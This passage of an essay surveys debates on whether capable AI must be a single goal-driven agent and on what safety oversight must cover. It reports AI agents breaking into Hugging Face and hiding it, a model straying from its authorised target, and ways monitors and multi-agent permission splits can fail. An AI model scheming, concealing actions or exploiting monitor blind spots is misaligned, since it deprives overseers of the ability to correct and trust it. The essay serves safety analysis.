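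The argument that one agent must have all the abilities is that each step of general reasoning needs an objective. But "estimate the chance that this bridge will hold" is an objective, and a system meets it by producing a number. If general intelligence can take any objective, as Ruthenis also says, it can take that one. Answering a hard question still requires a system to choose which smaller questions to pursue, so some goal pursuit happens inside the calculation. Ruthenis and Bengio's team disagree about whether training can confine goal pursuit to the calculation.

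Recent models don't settle this question. They have helped with proofs and AI research, and they can also scheme, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide it. But a more capable model isn't always more inclined to misbehave, since GPT-5.6 Sol strayed from its authorised target and the more capable Astra didn't. Ruthenis, whose remaining hope is an AGI that can plot but doesn't want to, could accept that result. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to train an equally capable system without rewarding it for results and see whether it plotted too.

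Herd makes the more modest claim that people will combine the abilities even if they could keep them apart. Herd's earlier essay, *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”*, predicts that developers who built an AGI without agency would quickly add both agency and the ability to teach itself, because these are fairly easy to "bolt on". *Real AGI* adds that the abilities strengthen one another. For example, a system that learns can keep the results of slow reasoning and reason faster the next time.

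A tester can check for this effect with four runs. Suppose a model scores 20 by itself, 30 with a memory, 40 with more time to reason and 80 with both. Adding the separate gains of 10 and 20 to the original score gives only 50, so the other 30 points come from the combination and would not show up in tests of each addition alone.

One reader of *Real AGI* expected the connections between subsystems to be a bottleneck, because a system would have to learn them. Herd had worked on two projects that connected subsystems and agreed that it was a nightmare, but he expected language models to do much of the connecting themselves. Another reader pointed out that a lab's promise to build only some of the abilities does little good if other labs build the rest.

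Herd has been largely right about abilities that software around a model can supply. The newsletter Interconnects similarly calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models use stored notes more successfully, though unevenly. For example, Claude ignored an irrelevant note that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up. Learning that changes a model's weights has proved harder to add, and developers still do most of it.

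### Byrnes's sealed box

Byrnes gives a different reason to expect goals in any sufficiently capable system. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He thinks today's language models are fairly nice because they rely almost entirely on imitation. He argues that going far beyond human knowledge would require search, which he expects to produce ruthless systems unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

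Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented science and industry. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so Byrnes concludes that they would have to select ideas by their results. Over the centuries, the influence of human text would fade.

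If he is right, dividing the abilities among many agents doesn't avoid the problem, since the box already contains millions of agents. The bakery team could have the same problem if its trainer keeps whichever programs earn the most money, because the team will then come to favour profit even though no member was aiming for it.

A commenter objected that people also learn from results without being ruthless, because they have social instincts, and that a model might pick up something similar from human writing. Byrnes agrees about people, but in *Foom & Doom 2* he writes that programmers don't yet know how to build an equivalent of those instincts into the "brain-like" systems he expects, and that those systems wouldn't learn by imitating text.

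The same essay uses some partly invented numbers to show how much of today's models' ability comes from imitation. A model's chance of writing a difficult proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after imitation, 1% after training on feedback and 30% after training with checkable rewards. Imitation then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the improvement, or 95%. But the later stages still make success 300 times as likely, turning a model that nearly always fails into a useful one. Imitation could supply most of a model's knowledge while rewards have a large influence on how it behaves.

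Byrnes expected training with checkable rewards to make scheming more common relative to real niceness. The evidence so far is mixed. The break-in at Hugging Face fits his expectation, but Astra's restraint and the fall in instrumental reasoning that Alparslan and colleagues found in OLMo do not. The interviewer in *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* had been surprised by how capable the coding agent Claude Code had become while remaining friendly and open to correction.

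OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof this year also bears on Byrnes's argument, because it shows that language models can go beyond human knowledge in at least one field. Byrnes had thought such advances would more likely need a new kind of AI. Mathematics suits language models because a proof checker can pick out the correct proofs, which supports his point about the box. His prediction of ruthlessness concerns systems well beyond today's, so the friendliness of current models is only weak evidence against it. Researchers could test his argument better with a smaller box, by isolating a team of agents for a month, letting it keep its discoveries, and then measuring its progress and behaviour.

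### What safety work has to cover

If one agent has all the abilities, safety work has to cover that agent's goals, including how they change as it learns. Checking a sample of its decisions may not be enough. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months building a company. A weaker AI that checks one in a thousand of its decisions can't judge them without knowing what the first AI has learned in that time. The guardrail in Bengio's design would have the same problem if it had to evaluate an agent whose knowledge exceeded its own.

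When the abilities are spread over many agents, their interactions need checking too. One agent may have permission to read customers' records but not to send email, and another may have the reverse. Neither can leak the records alone, but the first can pass them to the second, which can email them out. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this general problem as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the whole system. A team could also have all of Ngo's traits, or meet all of Carlsmith's conditions, even if no single member does.

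Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Agents might have to leave a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if they cause harm. Automatic controls could slow trading when activity surges. To stop an agent safely, an overseer would also need to track every job the agent had passed to others.

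The layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous events, all four will miss one event in 10,000. If the agents and their monitors are copies of one model, a trick that works on one may work on all of them, and the share of events that every layer misses could be closer to one in ten.

Finally, the general ability may lie in a company's development process. Freezing a model then gives little lasting protection, because the company can train another. Safety work has to cover who chooses which skills to develop next, who may use them and who can stop a release. Drexler expected human organisations to pursue money and power using AI services that had no such aims themselves. The law can already treat a firm as a single legal person and hold it responsible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for groups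 of agents, and would also tie each agent to a verified legal owner.

Outsiders can assess an organisation only if it gives them access, and the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show that little of the evidence may become public. A regulator assessing the development process would need a right to see such evidence and a secure way to handle it.
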